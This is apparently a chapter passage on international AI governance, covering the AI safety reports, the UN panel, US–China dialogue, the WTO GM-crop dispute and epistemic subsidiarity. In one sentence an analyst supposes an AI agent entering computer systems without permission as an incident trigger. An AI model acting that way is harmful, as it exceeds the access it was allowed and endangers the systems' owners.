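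The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives structural risks their own category, but a smaller one than in the first edition, published in January 2025. The first edition's category also included market concentration, the gap in AI research between countries, and environmental harm. It warned that if hospitals, banks and other services all depended on a few models, one flaw could disrupt them together. The 2026 edition focuses on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and has no section on market concentration, though it still describes competitive pressure as something that makes risk management difficult.

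A narrower scope allows a more thorough examination of each subject. On jobs, the report described disagreement among economists about how large the effects will be. Early studies had found little change in overall employment, although demand for younger workers seemed to be falling in some occupations exposed to AI. These findings are useful to a government, but they do not settle whether it should act before the losses are clear.

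The United States backed the first edition but not the second. American officials may have objected to being associated with an international safety project, whatever its findings, so the lack of backing does not mean that they had found a scientific error.

### The UN panel and the American vote against it

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments, and no more than two may have the same nationality or employer. Their main task is to write an annual summary of the evidence, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

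The panel's mandate is broader than that of Bengio's report. It covers the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as its risks, and is not limited to general-purpose models. The panel can therefore study both a simple welfare algorithm in a poor country and a frontier model in California. Like the summits, it must exclude military uses.

States agreed on the panel's mandate more easily than on its membership. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members, two of them American, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 states did not vote. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority.

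To earn trust, Bengio's writers rely mainly on scientific reputation and control over their own text, while the UN panel adds a vote by states and a deliberate balance of regions. An official who thinks scientists from rich countries define the dangers too narrowly may find the UN panel more credible, but one who distrusts the UN will not care about its regional balance. As with the IPCC, agreement among experts may not be enough to persuade a country's public. But the American vote is weak evidence of what Americans in general would accept, since the first edition of Bengio's report had US backing under a different administration.

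The panel's first annual report was due in time for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Governments can discuss its findings there but have no duty to act on them.

### China's action plan and cooperation organisation

Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with provisional headquarters in Shanghai.

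Much of the plan is about spreading AI by building infrastructure, sharing data and open models, setting standards, and helping developing countries. Its safety section calls for risk assessments, testing, different treatment for different levels of risk, and sharing information about threats. The plan supports the UN panel and the Geneva dialogue. Its proposals place no obligations on other governments.

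Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. President Xi Jinping made a similar argument at the same conference a year later. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he said unequal access could create "new historical injustices" and that AI should not be one country's "solo performance". He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

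Internationally, Chinese leaders raise inequality and concentrated power mainly as issues between states. They are less interested in the power that a government or a domestic company gains over citizens. This framing also serves China's interests, because its developers offer many open models and American export controls restrict its access to chips. The complaint may still be valid, and many poorer countries share it.

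### Which risks remain when more governments sign

The summit texts and the Chinese plan compare as follows. None of them creates a binding duty.

| Text | Backing | Main dangers | Structural concerns | Promised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Misuse, loss of control, possible catastrophe | Digital divide | Research network; companies urged to disclose their plans |
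| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Damage to reliable information | Jobs, inequality, market concentration | Observatories to study jobs; support for public-interest AI |
| China's plan, 2025 | One government | General safety and security risks | Unequal access between countries | Proposed cooperation organisation |
| New Delhi, 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | Security and trust, in general terms | Skills and unequal access | Voluntary principles and shared resources |

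As the number of signatories grew, the summit statements dropped the warning of catastrophe and gave more prominence to inequality. They still discussed jobs, but focused increasingly on opportunities to train people rather than on possible job losses. Market concentration appeared in the Paris statement and became a question of access in New Delhi. No summit text treats the race between developers as a risk.

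The number of signatories may not be the cause. Each host chose its summit's agenda, and Britain wanted to focus on safety, while France and India wanted to focus on investment and development. The American government had also changed by the later summits. Comparing two summits with the same host and subject but different numbers of participants would be a better test, but nobody has held such a pair.

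The pattern for obligations is a little clearer. Companies at the Seoul summit made the most demanding promise at any of these meetings, and it covered severe risks that a developer can look for in its own model. Governments have promised to study AI's effects on jobs and widen access to AI, but not to keep job losses or a company's market power below any limit.

### The US–China dialogue and its two names

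The United States and China are the countries best placed to slow an AI race, because most leading developers are based there. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of safety talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials thought the talks could also benefit Washington by revealing China's advances and weaknesses.

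The first session took place in New York in September, during trade negotiations. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the session. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry placing the talks under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Economic officials were therefore in charge, rather than the scientists who write the safety reports.

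After Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September, the White House announced a "U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Chinese officials mostly kept calling the talks a dialogue on AI. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) shows Beijing presenting the talks partly as a way to develop the technology.

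The disagreement is probably smaller than the names suggest. AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but Trump uses it for AI in general. The American title therefore does not mean that the two governments have agreed to negotiate about systems that surpass humans.

The US and Chinese descriptions of the dialogue overlap. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House said the dialogue would cover risks and benefits, and that the channel would help calm serious incidents. In a November speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Xi emphasized preventing safety risks and keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump,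 calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither side's public description mentions jobs or the power of AI companies.

The incident channel comes closest to a practical obligation, but InfoCom notes that the White House did not say when it would start, which incidents would qualify or what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent entering computer systems in either country without permission could be one trigger. He argues that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

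These are events that someone can detect and report. The channel is poorly suited to most structural risks, such as falling wages or a company becoming too powerful, because they develop gradually, with no single event to report. It could still reduce one structural risk, that either government might mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate.

The leaders also discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the new agreement does not appear in any written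 statement from the talks. Even if both governments keep the agreement, a human commander could still decide to fire first in a crisis.

Neither government has agreed to slow AI development. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued new restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, which China opposed. At the regional summit there, Trump promised to block any "globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's report on the incident channel, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He notes that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

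The White House had said in September that the next exchange would take place by November. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. Xi and Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen, but that was a leaders' meeting, not the planned session. Neither government appears to have published an account of the session by early December, so it is uncertain whether it took place. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* had said that details of the incident channel should follow within days of the Shenzhen meeting. Until the two governments settle those details, each can decide for itself whether a break-in like the one at Hugging Face is serious enough to report.

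## Whether states can agree on structural risks: lessons from the GM trade dispute

The dispute over GM crops at the World Trade Organization (WTO) is good evidence of what happens when countries with different ideas of proof have to follow one enforceable rule. The joint statements on AI that governments have signed since 2023 are weak evidence of this because they are not binding. WTO members may restrict imports to protect health or the environment, but they must have a scientific justification and complete approval procedures without "undue delay". In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained that the European Communities, the EU's name in WTO documents at the time, had broken these rules.

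### A narrow complaint

The EU approved almost no new GM products between 1998 and 2004. In June 1999 five member governments announced they would hold up approvals until the EU had stricter legislation. Six countries also banned some GM crops that the EU had already approved. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010), American maize exports to the EU fell from an average of about $300 million a year to less than a tenth of that, because exporters could not easily separate approved varieties from the rest. UNCTAD notes that the American government also worried Europe's example was leading developing countries to restrict GM products.

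*Of Executive Preferences and Societal Constraints* (Young 2011) shows that the United States made more modest demands than the attack on the whole European system that most observers expected. The US accepted that the EU could have its own approval system for GM products, and asked only that the EU follow its own procedures and that member states lift bans with no scientific basis. It did not challenge the EU's labelling rules.

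Canada and Argentina went further. According to the WTO panel's report, *European Communities* (2006), they argued in their submissions that GM and ordinary crops were "like products", which a government must treat alike. If the panel had agreed, it would have come close to making the American product framing a rule of world trade.

### What the panel decided and what it avoided

The EU denied ever having a moratorium. It also argued that the panel did not need to rule on one, but the panel rejected this argument, according to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* reports that the panel found in September 2006 that a moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003, and that the EU had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 product applications in the complaint.

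A summary on InforMEA explains that the panel treated the moratorium as a decision to postpone decisions, so the moratorium itself did not count as a health measure. The EU had broken the rules by being slow, and the panel did not have to decide whether the EU had been too cautious.

The panel treated the national bans differently, finding that all of them broke the agreement. The EU's own scientific committees had already given opinions on these crops, so the panel concluded that governments had enough evidence to carry out a proper risk assessment and could not rely on an exception for provisional measures. None of the governments had produced an adequate assessment.

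FoodNavigator-USA's *WTO GM food ruling ignores safety question* (2006) reported that the panel did not examine whether GM products are safe or whether they are "like" conventional ones. *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of the interim ruling, lists three more questions the panel did not examine: whether the EU could require approval before sale, whether its product-by-product assessments complied with WTO law, and whether its scientific committees had reached the right conclusions.

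The EU had also invoked the precautionary principle. The panel noted that lawyers still disagreed about whether it was a general principle of international law, and wrote that "prudence suggests that we not attempt to resolve this complex issue".

The panel thus avoided the question that most divided the two sides, which was whether genetic engineering itself calls for special caution. But it still favored one way of knowing over others. A government that wanted to keep a ban had to defend it with a risk assessment and could not rely on public distrust or a preference for traditional farming instead.

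### What changed in Europe

The ruling did not require the EU to change its legislation, and the EU kept its separate approval system, its labels and its role for national ministers. It did approve more products. By Young's count, it approved 23 GM varieties for food and animal feed between 2004 and March 2010, most of them after the ruling. (If ministers could not muster a large enough majority for or against a product, the European Commission had to adopt the approval itself.)

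Growing GM crops was more contentious. The EU approved only one new crop for cultivation in those years, an industrial starch potato, in March 2010. Meanwhile, more countries banned an insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved in 1998: Hungary in 2005, France in 2008, and Germany and Luxembourg in 2009. The last three bans came after the panel had ruled against earlier ones for lacking a proper risk assessment.

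The complainants mostly settled for talks. Canada in 2009 and Argentina in 2010 accepted twice-yearly meetings with European officials. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in January 2008, then agreed a month later to suspend the arbitration, and USTR still lists the case as pending. Young, who interviewed officials and lobbyists on both sides, attributes this restraint to the American administration and the European Commission, which were each closer to the other side's position than most of their own constituents were and had some freedom to act on that. His explanation does not rely on civic epistemology, but it also does not explain why European voters and ministers resisted for so long.

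In 2015 the EU changed its rules on national bans to let member states restrict GM cultivation on grounds other than those in the EU's environmental risk assessment (European Parliament, 2015). Governments had previously needed new evidence about the crop, but they could now object that GM maize did not suit their farming policy. Latvia's agriculture minister, quoted on a University of Reading page, defended the change as "in line with the subsidiarity principle". By October, 19 countries had opted out for all or part of their territory, although World Grain's *19 E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation* (2015) reported that this would not change what farmers grew.

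The EU moved towards the American framing only twenty years after the ruling. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a law on newer gene-editing techniques that regulates plants by their final genetic make-up instead of how breeders made them, according to WAM's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* (2026). Plants with more complex changes stayed under the old GM rules. The MEP who led the law through Parliament argued that it would help innovation, competitiveness and food security. Economic arguments seem to have done more than trade law to change the EU's framing.

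### Epistemic subsidiarity

Jasanoff and several colleagues submitted a brief in the WTO case arguing that the right kind of risk assessment depends on how much people know about a product and how far they agree on regulating it. They considered both knowledge and agreement low for GM crops. They concluded that the WTO should check that a government had deliberated properly, not impose one method on everyone, but the panel was not persuaded.

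Subsidiarity, in EU law and elsewhere, means taking decisions at the lowest level of government that can handle them. *Epistemic Subsidiarity* (Jasanoff, 2013) extends the idea from what a polity decides to how it reasons. Jasanoff compares a country's way of establishing facts for public decisions to its choice of voting system, which other countries normally respect even if they would not adopt it. The differences she describes include who may take part. American law invites people with a personal stake in a decision, often an economic one, while elsewhere the right to a say may come from belonging to a trade union or professional society.

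She describes three forms of epistemic subsidiarity, which ask progressively more of the countries involved.

Under coexistence, different systems operate side by side, and each state's main duty is to avoid undermining the others' choices. The EU uses the term for its policy of allowing both GM and non-GM farming. Coexistence works only if the systems can be kept separate. Honeybees collect pollen from both kinds of field, so organic beekeepers cannot guarantee honey free of GM pollen, however carefully farmers separate their crops.

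Under cosmopolitanism, states also try to understand one another's reasons and accept decisions that do not endanger their own legitimate aims. Unequal power makes this difficult. After the Bhopal disaster, Indian lawyers developed new ideas about when a multinational company should pay for harm caused by its subsidiary. An American judge sent the case back to India, and the Indian ideas had no influence on American law, even though the chemical technology had moved easily from West Virginia to Bhopal.

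Constitutionalism puts the different systems under shared higher principles that define what states owe each other, including the role science should play in their decisions. Jasanoff considers this the most demanding form because few countries have written such principles down. Courts sometimes imply them, as the US Supreme Court did in 1993 when it set a new test for admitting scientific evidence.

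The EU's 2015 opt-out is close to coexistence. It also shows an advantage of epistemic subsidiarity, because governments no longer had to present a political choice as a scientific finding. But a government could also invoke the principle to shield its farmers or AI companies, by claiming that its citizens reason differently. Jasanoff would protect only "legitimate" preferences but gives no test for legitimacy. The lack of a test would matter in any agreement with China, whose citizens cannot freely reject their government's way of establishing facts.

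### What the climate precedent adds

If states reason differently, one possible remedy is to give them a shared body of experts. The IPCC is the obvious precedent, and it established climate change as a global fact. Jasanoff (2010), in *A New Climate for Society*, argues that it also separated that fact from what it means to people. Nobody directly experiences a rise in the planet's average temperature. The IPCC is also not bound by any one country's tradition of testing official claims, so its reports reach countries that already have their own civic epistemologies.

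She uses a dispute between two economists, Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus, to show how people can agree on the science and still disagree about what to do. They differed partly over how much less a future loss should count than a present one. If a loss counts 1 percent less for each year of delay, it is worth spending about $37 today to prevent $100 of damage a century from now. At 5 percent, it is worth spending only about 76 cents. Climate scientists cannot settle which rate is right, because the choice depends partly on what people owe to those not yet born.

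Some groups have connected global climate science to their own lives. In 2005 the Inuk activist Sheila Watt-Cloutier and 62 others petitioned the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights over warming caused by the United States. They presented a rise in the average global temperature as an injury to particular people, which a legal body could at least consider.

However, the climate case does not show that differences of meaning were the main obstacle, because a government can accept every IPCC finding and still prefer other countries to pay for cutting emissions. A shared assessment of AI would face both differences of meaning and conflicting national interests. The scientists on the UN panel or behind the *International AI Safety Report* could establish that a few companies own most of the world's AI computing power, but not whether that share is too large, which measurement cannot settle.

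### Concentrated economic power in four systems

Suppose one American company's AI does the bookkeeping, hiring and customer service for most medium-sized firms in the United States, Britain, the EU and China. The company then raises its prices by 40 percent and starts selling accountancy services in competition with its own customers. The software works as intended and nobody has misused it. No published study examines such a case in all four jurisdictions, so the comparison below is inferred from how each has dealt with market power so far.

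In the United States, the experts would be economists hired by the opposing sides, and a judge would decide between them. The government or a rival would have to define a market and show that the company dominated it and had gained or kept that position unfairly, since a high price alone is not illegal. The usual remedy would be a court order. In the government's case over Google's search monopoly, filed in 2020, a federal judge ruled against the company in 2024. A year later he ordered it to share some data with rivals but refused to make it sell its browser. A complaint that the AI company had become too powerful in politics would have little place in such a trial.

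British politicians would probably turn to the Competition and Markets Authority, whose staff can gather evidence from customers and rivals and publish their conclusions. Under a law that took effect in 2025, the authority can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and write rules of conduct for it. It gave Google that status in search in October 2025. A reasoned inquiry by a trusted body would count as proof, and the natural remedy would be a tailored order, such as one requiring fair terms for customers who compete with the AI company. The authority would also need the confidence of ministers. In January 2025, ministers replaced its chair with a former head of Amazon's British business, another case of Britain looking to industry for its experts.

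EU officials would start with the legal category of "gatekeeper." The Digital Markets Act presumes that a very large company is a gatekeeper if its platform has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. Gatekeepers must follow a preset list of duties, so nobody has to prove harm in each case. However, the Act's list of covered services did not name AI models when the EU adopted it in 2022, and lawyers might argue for years about whether the bookkeeping software belonged on it. European legislators can address market power in a technology law when they want to. The gene-editing law of 2026 includes safeguards against market concentration, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*.

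In China, the market regulator and the internet regulator would take the lead, with advice from state institutes. Officials would probably treat dependence on an American supplier as enough proof of danger, and they would respond by moving firms to Chinese models. If the supplier were Chinese, the regulators could fine it and order it to change. In 2021 they fined Alibaba about 18 billion yuan for pressing merchants to sell only on its platform. The fine came a few months after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators, so outsiders could not easily tell whether officials were protecting merchants or disciplining a powerful businessman.

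The four governments could agree on the price increase and the number of customers, but they would be trying to prove different things: unlawful conduct, unfair treatment, gatekeeper status or foreign dependence. National interest would also cause some of this disagreement. The US government would have a reason to defend the company abroad, and the Chinese government would have a reason to exclude it, regardless of what Americans and Chinese accept as proof.

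### Agreeing on the facts first

One way to reach agreement is to settle the facts before negotiating rules. For concentrated power, an international panel could track who controls advanced chips, how many firms rely on one supplier, and how long it takes a customer to switch. This would stop governments from inventing their own figures, but the climate precedent suggests that the figures would not settle how much power is too much.

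States may not need to agree fully on the facts either. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals in September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. They agreed on initial cuts and a schedule for reviewing them as the evidence improved.

Rivalry makes it harder for states to agree on a shared assessment of structural risks. An American or Chinese official who regards advanced AI as a source of national power will want to hide how much computing power their country has and what its best models can do. Accurate information could even speed up a race, because a government that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Waiting for a complete shared assessment would also favour whoever is ahead. It seems more realistic for states to make a modest assessment of AI companies' market position while they negotiate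 than to finish a complete assessment first.

### Common rules with national discretion

States could also agree on a few common duties and leave the rest to each government, much as the WTO panel held the EU to its own timetable without judging its standards. An AI agreement might require every government to publish yearly figures on market concentration, review large mergers and finish each review by a deadline. The US could rely on courts, Britain on an expert authority and the EU on legal thresholds. This option is the closest to epistemic subsidiarity, and states would probably find it the easiest to agree to.

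Critics can object that a race between states cannot be left to national discretion. When Austria bans a GM maize, Austrian farmers bear most of the cost, and maize in neighbouring countries is no more dangerous than before. But if one country lets its AI companies grow without limit in the hope of getting stronger models, others may loosen their rules to keep up. Each government would be acting within its discretion, so the common rule would not stop them.

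The 2015 Paris climate agreement has a similar weakness. Countries must report their emissions and renew their targets, but they choose the targets themselves, and nobody can penalise them for choosing weak ones. Countries can also leave the agreement, as the United States has done twice.

States could partly solve this problem by agreeing on a common limit, such as how much computing power one company may control before it must give others access, and leaving each government to decide only which experts check compliance and what evidence they use. Each government would still have to believe the others' experts, which is the mutual recognition that Jasanoff calls cosmopolitanism. An American official may find it hard to accept a certificate from a Chinese regulator whose records nobody outside the government can see.

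The objection is also weaker for some structural risks than for others. If hiring software keeps people with gaps in their CVs out of retail jobs in Germany, Germany can act without waiting for the United States or China. The objection is much stronger for military uses of AI, where a state that holds back could leave itself vulnerable. Concentrated economic power falls between the two, because governments may tolerate a dominant company at home if it helps them compete abroad.

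### The same measure for different reasons

States could also agree on a measure without agreeing on why they want it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls these "incompletely theorized agreements". He developed the idea in the 1990s mainly to explain how judges with different moral views can decide a case together. Outside the courts, people can agree to protect an endangered species even if some value it for its own sake, others want to keep an ecosystem stable, and others hope to find new medicines.

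For the bookkeeping company, the shared measure might be a requirement that suppliers let customers take their data and switch to a competitor at little cost. American officials could support this as a way to increase competition, British officials as fair dealing, the EU as part of a single market, and China as protection against foreign dependence. None would have to accept the others' experts or their idea of what counts as proof. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached an understanding that humans should control decisions about nuclear weapons. This may be an agreement of the same kind, since neither had to explain it in the other's terms.

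Such an agreement is likely to become hard to apply when a new case depends on the reasons behind it. If the dominant supplier were a Chinese state-owned company, Washington might see the worst kind of dependence where Beijing saw no harm. The parties would then need a judge, who would need a reason for choosing between them. The WTO panel could avoid the deepest disagreement about GM crops by deciding the moratorium claim on delay alone, but an AI tribunal might not have a similar option.

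The race to develop AI also makes agreement harder. Rules on switching suppliers are fairly easy to agree on, partly because they would not slow development much. A measure that did slow it, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model, would require both sides to give something up. Each government might accept such a measure for its own reasons, but would still need to know that the other was complying.

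### Arms control without a shared way of knowing

Arms control is the best evidence that states can agree to such sacrifices without reasoning alike. The United States and the Soviet Union had very different ways of producing and testing public knowledge, and Soviet citizens could hardly question their government's claims. Yet in 1963 the two countries agreed, with Britain, to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1972 they limited their long-range missiles, relying largely on satellites to check each other's compliance.

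But the 1963 treaty also suggests that the two sides could agree without a shared way of knowing, as long as each could check compliance with its own instruments and experts. The treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad and to distinguish from earthquakes. Talks on banning those tests failed over inspections on Soviet territory. The Americans wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviets offered no more than three.

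In 1972, states agreed on a convention banning biological weapons without creating an inspection system. The ban did not stop the Soviet Union, which had joined the convention, from secretly running a large biological weapons programme.

Domestic standards of proof also mattered. When President Jimmy Carter asked the US Senate to approve another missile treaty in 1979, opponents doubted that the country could still monitor Soviet missile tests, because it had just lost its listening posts in Iran. The Senate never approved the treaty, though the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was also a major reason. Negotiators may not need a common civic epistemology, but each government still has to satisfy whoever must approve the agreement at home.

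For AI, the closest equivalents to missiles are advanced chips and the large data centres that house them. Inspectors could count the chips, and satellites can detect the buildings and their power supplies, though not what the chips are computing. A limit on training very large models might therefore work somewhat like arms control, if both governments wanted one.

Concentrated economic power is harder to check in this way. An inspector could verify how many chips a company owns, but the company's power may also come from contracts, customer data or influence over ministers. Governments would first have to agree which of these to count, and that would bring back the disagreements about proof that arms control negotiators could often avoid.
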